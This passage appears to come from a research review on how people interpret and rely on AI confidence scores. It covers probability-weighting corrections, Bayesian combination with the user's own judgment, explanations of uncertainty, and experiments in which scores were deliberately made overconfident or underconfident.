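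A randomised experiment with loan specialists by Hoong and a co-author also suggests that fine gradations can hinder decisions. The specialists made better decisions when they saw a coarser version of the AI's risk score than when they saw the continuous score or had no AI at all. Coarsening removes many of the middling values that people might misjudge, but it also makes a display easier to use, so the result doesn't establish that misjudged middling values were the cause.

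### Probabilities that feel smaller than they are

According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues applied this idea to the probabilities that AI systems display. They used the theory's standard weighting function:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

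Here *p* is the probability on the screen, *w*(*p*) is how large it feels, and *γ* sets the amount of distortion, with *γ* = 1 meaning none. The researchers used 0.71, a value an earlier international survey found for Americans. By this formula, the insurance clerk's 87% feels like about 75%.

The formula predicts that every score from 50% to just below 100% will feel too low, with the largest gaps between 80% and 90%, so people will give confident answers too little weight. An overconfident AI, like those in Sun and colleagues' experiment, could hide this tendency. In that experiment, people would have trusted a score of 85% too much even if it felt like 73%.

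Nizri and colleagues' remedy is to distort the displayed number in the opposite direction, so that it feels like the true probability. The function has no simple inverse, so they used an approximation:

$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\left(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The table gives the results of both formulas for *γ* = 0.71.

| Model's probability | How large it feels | What the corrected display shows |
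|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 80% | 68% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 99.8% |

The approximation is off by less than one percentage point on average, but it overshoots at high probabilities. An exact inverse would show 97% for a probability of 90%. For 95%, the approximation gives slightly more than 100%, so a working system would need a cap.

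The researchers tested the correction in two experiments. In one, 150 people saw an AI's probability of rain and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, then could change their rating after seeing the AI's probability that the borrower would repay it. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each. Some groups saw the neural network's raw or calibrated probabilities, and others saw corrected versions of either. For a further group, the outcomes were unrelated to the probabilities.

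Calibration alone cut the average gap between probabilities and outcomes from about nine percentage points to under one for rain, and from about six to under one for loans. But it made little difference to how closely people's decisions followed the probabilities. The correlation rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans. When the researchers also applied the correction, the correlation was significantly higher than with calibration alone in both experiments. People reported less trust in the display with random outcomes, but their stated trust did not differ significantly among the other displays.

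These results are consistent with people underweighting high probabilities, but they don't prove that this is the cause. The correction also spreads the numbers out, turning 30% and 80% into 26% and 94%, and a wider spread can raise a correlation by itself. The group with random outcomes saw similar probabilities and had a significantly lower correlation, so people did take account of whether the numbers proved useful. But that comparison can't show whether the wider spread helped raise the correlation when the numbers were informative. The researchers also didn't ask participants how likely 90% felt.

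More importantly, people can follow a score closely and still make bad decisions. The experiments had no group without a score, and the researchers did not report whether people who saw corrected scores cancelled the right activities or approved the right loans more often. The correction also makes the display hard to explain honestly. People may respond better to a screen that shows 94% for answers that are right 80% of the time, but only if they don't know what the number means.

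### Combining the score with what the user knows

Suppose a user who is right 65% of the time disagrees with an AI on a yes/no question, and the AI has a well-calibrated score of 70%. How likely is it that the AI is right? It isn't 70%, because the user's disagreement is evidence too. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and the user and the AI make mistakes independently of each other, then

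$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.70 \times 0.35}{0.70 \times 0.35 + 0.30 \times 0.65} \approx 0.56$$

When the AI and the user disagree, the probability that the AI is right is the chance that the AI is right and the user wrong, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of the reverse. If they agree, the same method gives a probability of about 81% that both are right. The 70% on the screen is correct only for someone with no opinion of their own.

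In practice, the AI and the user often make mistakes on the same cases, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' income task. The next table compares independent mistakes with an invented pattern in which both are wrong together more often. In both columns, the AI is right on 70% of cases and the user on 65%.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 455 | 550 |
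| Only the AI right | 245 | 150 |
| Only the user right | 195 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 105 | 200 |
| AI right when they disagree | 56% | 60% |
| AI right when they agree | 81% | 73% |

When a user and an AI tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because the AI's answer is less independent of the user's. Users can't tell from a confidence score alone whether their mistakes overlap with the AI's.

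Agarwal and colleagues measured how radiologists handle this problem. Their model of how someone updates an opinion is

$$\log O_{\text{after}} = b \cdot \log L_{\text{AI}} + d \cdot \log O_{\text{own}}$$

where *O* stands for the odds that an abnormality is present, before and after seeing the AI's prediction. *L* is how many times likelier that prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. An ideal reasoner has *b* and *d* equal to 1, and works out *L* with their own evidence already taken into account. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, and treated its prediction as independent of their own, though both came partly from the same X-ray.

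The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is more dangerous because it can lead someone to adjust their judgment too far or even in the wrong direction. Someone who only underweights the AI adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so the AI can't make their decisions worse. The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray and had shown them 50 example cases, so a lack of information about the AI did not cause the double-counting.

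People don't follow the rules of probability when they combine advice with their own judgment, even when the advice comes without a score. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each looked at 160 photographs and estimated the probability that the person shown was over 21, before and after an AI recommended an answer. If an AI that is right 80% of the time says the person is not over 21, someone whose estimate was 50% should lower it to 20%, while someone at 95% should drop only to about 83%. Participants instead changed their estimates more when the AI contradicted a firm opinion than when they were undecided. The pattern was the same among the roughly half who knew the AI's accuracy and how its developers had trained it.

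A score also doesn't show what the AI has left out. Suppose the insurance clerk notices that the garage on the repair invoice had closed down before the date of the repair, which is 20 times as common among fraudulent claims as among genuine ones. If the software has already taken this into account, the claim still has an 87% chance of being genuine. If it hasn't, and the fact is unrelated to the rest of its evidence, the odds that the claim is genuine fall from 87:13 to about 1:3, or a 25% chance. The clerk should approve the claim in the first case and investigate it in the second, but the screen shows "Genuine, 87%" in both. A list of reasons that didn't mention the garage would at least give the clerk reason to suspect that the software had missed it.

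An X-ray may show a cloudy area that could be pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely. The AI saw only the X-ray. When radiologists could also read the patient's history, their estimates were 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) center their model on such differences in information. The effect of AI advice in their model depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

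*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* provides evidence that showing people what information an algorithm uses can help. In one online experiment, people predicted demand for 20 products using an algorithm's forecasts. They tended to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, which increased their error by 20% to 61%. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas, and a shopkeeper knows that a festival will add 20. The best forecast is 120. But if the shopkeeper makes a separate forecast of 90 and averages the two, the result is 95, which is worse than the algorithm's forecast alone.

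In a second experiment, people also learned which features the algorithm used, and their error fell by 25%. In a third, encouraging people to adjust the forecast using only their private information reduced error by 34%. The task involved numerical forecasts instead of confidence scores, but the difficulty is the same. Knowing what the AI left out doesn't always help, though. It didn't stop the radiologists from double counting, and Zhang and colleagues' participants gained nothing from learning that the AI ignored marital status.

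### Isn't a good score still the best guide?

A well-calibrated score may still be the most useful single fact for deciding when to defer to an AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls confidence scores "especially valuable" among the signals people have, and argues that an AI helps people decide better when its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For a user who knows nothing about a case, a well-calibrated score equals the AI's chance of being right, which is more definite than anything they could learn from an explanation they can't check.

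If both kinds of error are equally bad, the user in the earlier example can make the right decision by comparing 70 with 65, without working out the 56%. The exact figure matters when one kind of error is worse, or when the user has to decide how much money or effort to risk on the answer.

The objection assumes that people know what the number means. Unclear scales and differing interpretations therefore remain problems with a score shown without explanation, though not with scores in general, and a sentence of explanation might remove them. The "insecure overachiever" effect and distorted weighting could persist even with a clear score, but they would only mean that people don't get its full value. The evidence for these two effects is also indirect.

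The strongest explanation is the difficulty of combining a score with one's own knowledge, because it can affect even someone who understands the score perfectly and reasons well. An ideal reasoner who knew how the AI's confidence related to their own could always use a calibrated score. But *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) considers people who follow a simpler, apparently sensible rule of trusting the AI more when its confidence is higher. It proves that in some situations, these people can never make the best decisions with calibrated scores alone. The scores must also be aligned with the user's own confidence, which roughly means that an outcome should not be less likely when both the user and the AI are more confident in it.

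Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this with a card game and 703 participants. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Three groups had the same perfectly calibrated AI. It gave each probability for two piles, one with a larger share of red cards than that probability and one with a smaller share, so its probabilities were correct on average.

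In the worst-aligned group, the game showed players extra black cards from the redder pile and extra red cards from the other one. Players who saw a lot of red were therefore more likely to have the pile with fewer red cards, and the AI's confidence score didn't show this. In rounds where the first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to make the best final guess than players in the worst-aligned group. The AI was perfectly calibrated in all three groups, so calibration can't explain the difference.

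The researchers rigged the card game to mislead people, and ordinary tasks may rarely be so misleading. They also adjusted the AI's scores for a fourth group to better fit the players' own confidence, which improved final guesses by only about two percentage points. A later theoretical paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), adds that perfect alignment can make learning the best decision rule more efficient. To align the scores, however, designers need to know how confident users were before seeing the AI's answer, and a display with only a score doesn't collect that information.

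## Does explaining what the score means help?

Few experiments have directly tested whether explaining a confidence score improves trust calibration, and their results are disappointing. An explanation should help if a bare number misleads because it lacks context, but in the closest test, explaining why an AI was sure or unsure made no detectable difference to when people relied on it. Telling people how well the AI does on similar cases looks more promising, though it worked no better than a confidence score.

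### Explaining why the AI is unsure

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. (This is not the Warren team that interviewed chatbot users.) A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (a mid-sized open model from 2024), judged each of eight claims true or false and gave a certainty percentage. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group of 69 saw only the verdict and the percentage, another 69 also read an explanation of the verdict, and 70 read an explanation of the certainty. Everyone could open the two pieces of evidence that the model had used.

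One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. The explanation of the verdict was that the claim distorts a quotation, which actually says that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The explanation of the certainty listed phrases that had raised or lowered the percentage. A headline denying that a professor had said windmills "never generate" enough energy raised it because the headline contradicts the claim, but the words "never generate" in the same headline lowered it because the model matched them with the claim. A careful reader could conclude that the certainty was low for a bad reason, and that the verdict was more likely to be right than 31% suggests. Other readers might just be confused, and one participant called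 some of the explanations of certainty "very contradictory".

The table shows how often each group used the model's verdict.

| | Percentage only | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| AI wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High certainty | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Confidence in own decision (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |

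Reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers (Sun, 2026), also reports no significant difference in a separate test of over-reliance (*p* = .307). People who read about the certainty used the fewest wrong verdicts, but they also used the fewest right ones. The gap between their rates of using right and wrong verdicts was 39 percentage points, compared with 37 for people who saw only the percentage. Neither explanation changed how confident people were in their decisions.

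The study's design made it hard for an explanation of the score to help. The researchers chose the claims so that verdicts with high certainty (above 50%) and verdicts with low certainty were both right exactly half the time. This let them separate the effect of certainty from the effect of correctness, but it also meant that even someone who understood the percentage perfectly would have gained nothing by using it. People who saw only the percentage still followed high-certainty verdicts 21 percentage points more often than low-certainty ones. When the certainty was explained, the difference was 12 points. Relying less on a useless score would be sensible, but the drop could easily be chance.

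The percentage was also unusual. The researchers based it on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over "true", "false" and "not enough information". They don't give the formula that turned entropy into a percentage, but a common one is

$$\text{certainty} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 3}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where the *p* values are the probabilities of the three labels. By this formula, a model that gave "false" a probability of 72%, "true" 20% and "not enough information" 8% would show a certainty of 31%. The task instructions in Sun's thesis describe the score as the AI's confidence that its verdict is correct, so a reader would probably take 31% to mean that the verdict was more likely wrong than right. If the researchers did use this formula, participants learned what had moved the number while misunderstanding the number itself.

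### Reading the evidence instead

Participants could read the evidence, which was a better guide than the certainty percentage. They reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the certainty in 31%. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, 10% to 28% of people followed them. In this study the documents opened on the same screen, which took much less effort.

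The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Of the people who saw only the percentage, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who read an explanation of the certainty and 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict. The groups still told right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made up for the missing explanations. This access may also have protected people from persuasive explanations of wrong verdicts, which misled the laypeople who judged skin lesions.

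But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't measure how much it helped. Sun reports that people used the AI's verdict 50% of the time when they said they had relied on the evidence and 64% when they said they hadn't. The evidence may have made them more critical, or they may have turned to it when they already had doubts. People who trusted the AI less did report using the evidence more.

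The researchers originally asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. In trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict. Rejecting a correct verdict then meant only doing more research, which is a smaller mistake than giving a wrong answer. This makes the under-reliance figures hard to compare with those from experiments where people had to commit to an answer.

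*AI, Take the Wheel* also found that people's appropriate switching increased by 12% when an explanation cited specific evidence from the question, which people could check. But that explanation was about the answer, and it helped people judge the answer directly rather than understand a score.

### Tracing a score to particular facts

An explanation of a score may be more useful if it gives people something to do. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, built a system that divides a prediction's uncertainty among the facts about a patient. A neural network compresses the patient's data and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar kinds of patients well, so a large error suggests that this patient is unlike those it learned from. The system weights the error on each fact by how much that fact matters to the prediction:

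$$\sigma = \sum_j \omega_j \, |x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

Here *x* is the patient's value for fact *j*, *x̂* is the network's reconstruction of it, and *ω* is the fact's share of the total importance. The sum is the uncertainty score, and each term is one fact's contribution.

In the paper's example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with an uncertainty of 0.916. His smoking contributed the most to that uncertainty, 0.48. An oncologist who saw this said that "smoker: yes" was not enough and that a doctor would need to know how much he smoked. The breakdown suggested what to ask the patient, in addition to prompting the caution that the score alone would have prompted.

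Wang and colleagues report that such explanations made medical experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones than uncertainty scores alone did. This is the improvement an explanation should bring, but only five experts took part. They also saw the score before the explanation, so some of the change may have come from looking at the case a second time.

An earlier approach was to show people what would have changed the score. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) used simple statistical models that predicted people's incomes or whether employees would leave their jobs. In one example, the model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earns less than $50,000. The explanation is that if the person had been a manager, the prediction would have been the same but the confidence would have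 been 30.1%.

To find such an example, the program looks for a similar person for whom the model makes the same prediction but with a confidence beyond some threshold *T*:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \left( \lVert x - x' \rVert_{1,w} + |U(x') - T| \right)$$

The first term keeps the invented person *x′* close to the real one, *x*, and the second keeps the new confidence *U*(*x′*) close to the threshold. In the example, the threshold was 45%, so the explanation shows why the confidence was 57.8% rather than less than 45%.

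The explanation leaves unclear what 57.8% means. The researchers defined confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two categories, so 0% is a guess and 100% is certainty. The same scale may have misled Schmidt and colleagues' participants. A confidence of 57.8% corresponds to a probability of about 79%, and 30.1% to about 65%. Someone could fully understand the explanation and still read 57.8% as barely better than a coin toss.

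Le and colleagues tested the explanations on 180 people, 90 for each kind of prediction. Participants saw three people at a time and had to pick the one the model would be most confident about. Those who had seen examples or charts of how the confidence changed did better than those who had not, and they rated the model more trustworthy (*p* < .005 for both).

The comparison group saw no confidence scores, so the benefit may have come from the scores as much as from the explanations. The experiment found that people could learn what made the model confident and that they trusted the model more. But participants never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so the experiment didn't measure whether they relied on the model at the right times. Their learning was also limited, because many wouldn't extend a pattern beyond the range in the chart, and some who had seen an example about sales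 representatives wouldn't apply it to laboratory technicians.

### How well does the AI do on similar cases?

Behzad and colleagues gave some people a record of the AI's past performance instead of an explanation of its score. Their 272 participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. One of the five groups, each of roughly 50 people, had no AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with its overall accuracy of 80%, a confidence score, or its accuracy on similar people. Everyone had ten practice rounds and then 40 paid ones, and learned after each decision whether it was right.

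The researchers trained a second model to find where the AI tended to go wrong. They took the AI's training data and replaced each person's income with a label for whether the AI had predicted it correctly. The second model was a decision tree, which sorts people into groups using a series of simple criteria, such as age and then hours worked. The screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, for example "AI accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%", next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

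The tree was only 66% accurate at separating the first model's right predictions from its wrong ones, on data with equal numbers of each, where guessing would get 50%. It was also trained on the first model's mistakes on familiar data, where that model was right 90% of the time, and these may differ from its mistakes on new people. Participants didn't see the questions in the tree, so they learned how reliable the AI was for a group but not what the group had in common.

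The table compares the four groups that had the AI's help. The last three rows show the odds that people followed its answer, relative to people who saw only the answer.

| | Answer alone | With overall accuracy | With confidence score | With accuracy on similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 79.0% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| AI right | 1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, case-level figures high | 1 | 1.3 (not significant) | 2.8 | 1.9 |
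| AI wrong, case-level figures low | 1 | 1.4 (not significant) | 0.61 | 0.55 |

People with either of the case-by-case figures did significantly better than people without AI, who were right 78.0% of the time. They also did slightly better than the AI itself, unlike Zhang and colleagues' participants. One likely reason is that they were nearly as accurate as the AI to begin with. The paper doesn't test whether either figure helped more than showing the AI's answer alone. By a rough calculation from its results, the score's 3.5-point lead over the answer alone is about twice its standard error, which is borderline. The 2.5-point lead of the figure for similar people is about 1.5 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

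Both figures made people follow the AI more when it was right. People also rejected more wrong answers when the figure was low but accepted more when it was high. These effects cancelled out, so neither figure significantly reduced over-reliance. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a low figure and half with a high one. With fewer confident errors, both figures would probably have reduced over-reliance more.

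The choice of cases also prevented a fair comparison of the two figures. The confidence score and the accuracy on similar people were always either both above 80% or both below it. A second model is most useful when it contradicts an overconfident score, but participants never saw that happen. No group saw both figures together, so the experiment tested replacing the score rather than explaining it.

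### One experiment, two conclusions

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for physicians, draws on a controlled study of 272 participants, which it describes as comparing five ways of communicating an AI's performance. This is almost certainly the experiment in the 2025 paper, since the numbers match and all four of that paper's researchers are among the article's five authors. Only three of the five groups were told anything about the AI's performance, because one had no AI and another saw only its answers. The participants were members of the public guessing incomes, so the advice to physicians rests on an analogy.

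The two texts differ on whether telling people the AI's overall accuracy helps. Behzad and colleagues write in their introduction that any level of information about the AI's performance improved results. The article for physicians concludes that stating overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all". The data support the article. People who knew that the AI was right 80% of the time scored only 0.6 percentage points higher than people who saw only its answers, which is about one more right decision in 160. "At all" is a little too strong, because with groups of this size the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three points.

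Stating the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that people followed it by about 30%. The increase was nearly the same whether the AI was right or wrong, though it was statistically significant only when the AI was right. People trusted the AI more, but their trust was no better calibrated, as one would expect when the stated accuracy is the same for every answer.

People can also give such a number too little weight. In their first experiment with visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues told students that the AI had been correct about 76% of the time, but the students got only about half of the puzzles right after seeing its answers. For each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, students' odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by about 42%.

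According to the article for physicians, information about performance on similar cases is also especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The 2025 data don't go that far. In that data, people who saw this information followed confident errors more often than people who saw only the answer. They followed them less often than people who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

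The article also suggests that calibration develops "through exposure rather than explanation", because participants made better decisions without reporting a better understanding of the AI. But all the groups had the same exposure, with feedback after every decision, so the experiment can't separate the effect of exposure from that of explanation. Feedback might well have helped people learn how reliable the scores were, but testing that would require a group without feedback.

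### Warning people about the AI's weaknesses

Another option is to tell people about an AI's weaknesses before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK who looked at an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Everyone saw the same kind of display, with a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the lesion was to be a melanoma, a second score for how familiar this type of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

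The five groups differed only in their introduction. The first saw no sample predictions, the second saw only confident ones, the third saw only unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction.

People who received the warning reported higher average trust in the predictions, about 73 out of 100 compared with 67 in the group without samples. They also estimated the AI's accuracy to be about six points higher. A warning may make a system seem more honest, or its makers more careful, but the researchers did not test this.

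Ventura and colleagues conclude that only disclosing the limitation reliably affected trust calibration, and only when people rated individual predictions. Their evidence is thin. They measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six benchmarks, including the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases each person saw. The group warned about the limitation differed significantly from the group without samples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy.

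These two groups also differed in whether they had seen samples. A better comparison is between the warned group and the group that saw the same mix of confident and unconfident samples without the warning. Their ratings of trust and accuracy did not differ significantly, so the warning itself may have had little effect.

The researchers also report that the set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the benchmarks, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers measured calibration. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 will look perfectly calibrated if the AI is right on 70% of their cases and 20 points off if it is right on 90%, even though they haven't noticed how accurate the AI is. The cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction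 for 5.4%.

Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They were never asked to accept or reject a diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would lead people to catch more errors.

### Which kinds of context have evidence behind them?

| Context | Evidence on trust calibration |
|---|---|
| What the number refers to | Largely untested on its own |
| The AI's overall accuracy | Behzad and colleagues found more agreement with the AI but no significant gain in accuracy |
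| Its accuracy on similar cases | Some support from Behzad and colleagues, but no advantage over a confidence score |
| Why the score is high or low | No effect in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking task. Favourable results from five experts in Wang and colleagues' study |
| What would change the score | Le and colleagues' participants predicted the model's confidence better, but did not make decisions with it |
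| The AI's known weaknesses | Ventura and colleagues found higher trust, with mixed results for calibration and no data on decisions |

We learn least from these experiments about the simplest kind of context, a sentence on what the number means. Researchers usually give it to everyone, as Zhang and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues did, so that participants understand the task. So even the groups without an explanation often knew more than the insurance clerk would.

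A direct test would be easy to run. Half of the clerks would see "Genuine, 87%", and the other half would see the same score with a note on how often past answers with similar scores had been right, with everything else kept the same. To keep the note honest, the designer would have to tell people if the score runs too high or too low.

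## What happens when the score is wrong, and can users learn to correct for it?

Telling people that a score runs too high or too low helps only if they can act on it. In an experiment with photographs of cities, people who got such a warning noticed the fault but made no better decisions. In another experiment, people learned to correct for bad scores after finding out 50 times in a row whether the AI had been right.

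A confidence score can do harm if it doesn't match how often the AI is right, or if nothing on the screen explains it. To measure the first harm, researchers have to change the scores and keep the display the same, while for the second they have to change the explanation and keep the scores the same. The evidence on inaccurate scores comes mainly from four studies in which researchers scripted the AI's answers and scores, so the results don't depend on how good AI models were at the time. None of the four had a group that saw answers without any indication of confidence, so they can show that inaccurate scores are worse than accurate ones, but not that they are worse than no scores.

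### Logic puzzles with helpful and misleading labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. A label described the AI as highly, moderately or slightly confident. The AI got half the puzzles right, while people in a pilot study got about 26% right.

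The label was helpful on eight puzzles, giving high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one, and misleading on seven, where it did the reverse. The other five had the middle label. Users' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between first and final answers on the puzzles with helpful labels, but by only 2 points on those with misleading ones. The 20-point gain comes from the AI's answer and the label together, so it doesn't measure how much a good score adds to the AI's answer.

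The researchers call the helpful labels "calibrated" and the misleading ones "miscalibrated", but their standard is stricter than model calibration. A perfectly calibrated AI still gets about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence wrong, and the researchers would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. Some of the harm they found would therefore remain even with a perfectly calibrated AI.

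The next table shows odds ratios for two kinds of mistake. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the right response.

| | Helpful label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Kept a wrong answer when the AI was right | 0.54 | 6.29 |

In the first row, the misleading label was high confidence, which increased over-reliance, but people who started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up. In the second row, the misleading label was low confidence, and most people who started with a wrong answer rejected the AI's right one. Underconfidence did more harm here, partly because people started with the wrong answer on most puzzles and needed the AI's help.

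Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same labels in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading labels may also have been harder, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that people sensed when the labels were misleading, because participants rated the AI's help as slightly less useful in those cases (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale). The ratings differed much more between high and low confidence (2.48 against 1.87).

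### Scores that were ten points off

Two online experiments used percentages and came closer to the insurance clerk's situation. Participants chose whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's choice with a confidence score and a coloured bar, and then chose again. Without the AI's help, they were right 65.1% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its scores averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in a third.

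In the first experiment, participants had ten practice photographs and then 30 more, and never found out whether any answer was right. They had trouble telling that the scores were off and tended to assume the scores were accurate. Overconfident scores significantly increased over-reliance, and underconfident scores significantly increased under-reliance. In both cases, people gained less from the AI's help than with accurate scores.

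Feedback during practice would hardly have exposed the fault, because ten answers are too few to judge calibration. Even an AI that really was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer of them right about a third of the time. Before a ten-point gap is twice as large as its standard error, a user needs to know the outcome of about 84 answers:

$$n = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{(0.10/2)^2} = 84$$

In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told participants before practice that their AI was "unconfident", "well-calibrated" or "overconfident", and explained the term. Participants learned after each practice photograph whether they had been right, and at the end of practice how accurate they and the AI had been. The 30 main photographs again came without feedback. Most participants now recognised that the scores were too high or too low, but their decisions were still worse than those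 of people with accurate scores.

| After the explanation | Underconfident AI | Well-calibrated AI | Overconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| How often people adopted its advice | 44.9% | 58.8% | 46.1% |
| Gain in accuracy from its help (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Both groups with bad scores adopted significantly less advice and gained significantly less accuracy than the group with good scores.

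### Why didn't knowing about the fault help?

With the overconfident AI, people who knew about the fault followed less wrong advice than people in the first experiment (*p* = .006). But they were more suspicious of everything the AI suggested, including its right answers, so under-reliance also rose, from 73.2% to 80.4% (*p* = .003). The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the gain in accuracy was about the same as before (*p* = .623).

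The underconfident AI is a clearer test of the warning. Its answers were right more often than its scores implied, so people warned of this should have followed them more. They didn't, and neither under-reliance (*p* = .218) nor the gain in accuracy (*p* = .780) changed significantly.

In both groups, distrust of the scores seems to have led participants to distrust the AI's predictions too. They trusted the predictions less than people with the well-calibrated AI did, although all three systems were equally accurate. Trust in the scores and trust in the predictions were strongly correlated (0.65), which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show which came first. The researchers suggest that people judge an AI as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

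Users also need to apply the warning selectively. Suppose each AI's scores are always ten points off its actual accuracy, and a participant is right 65% of the time. As a rough rule, the participant should switch to the overconfident AI's answer when its score is above 75%, and to the underconfident AI's answer when its score is above 55%. Without a warning, the threshold would be 65% for both, so the warning should change the decision only for scores between 65% and 75% with the overconfident AI, and between 55% and 65% with the underconfident AI. A general loss of trust can affect decisions outside these ranges too, and it is the wrong response to the underconfident AI, which is more accurate than its scores suggest.

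Correcting every score by subtracting ten points doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. The answers stay in the same order, so a score that separates right answers from wrong ones poorly will still do so.

The wording of the warning may have made things worse. To explain "overconfident", the researchers gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. The example for "unconfident" also used a 20-point gap. Anyone who took these figures literally would have overcorrected. The second experiment can't isolate the effect of the warning, because it combined the warning with feedback and accuracy figures, and the researchers compared its participants with people from a separate experiment.

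### Five confident mistakes

The city scores were off by a steady amount, whereas *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when an AI's useful scores temporarily become unreliable. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The questions had invented premises, such as the discovery of a painting in a hidden vault, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right and bet up to ten cents on their judgment. They then learned the outcome and won or lost the amount they had bet.

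In normal stretches, the AI was right 70% of the time, with scores between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. The researchers call these scores calibrated, although they averaged only about 57%. The scores were useful because they separated right answers from wrong ones well. Someone who accepted every answer with a score of at least 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% correctly. People who saw only normal answers averaged 89%, so they had learned to read the scores almost perfectly.

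A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with scores of 70% or more, then 45 normal ones. They bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group (*p* < .0001), and judged 78% of the answers correctly (*p* = .03). In place of the five wrong answers, a third group saw five right answers with scores of 40% or less. Their trust fell less, but they then won almost as little, at 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the second group and 5.2 for people who saw only normal answers.

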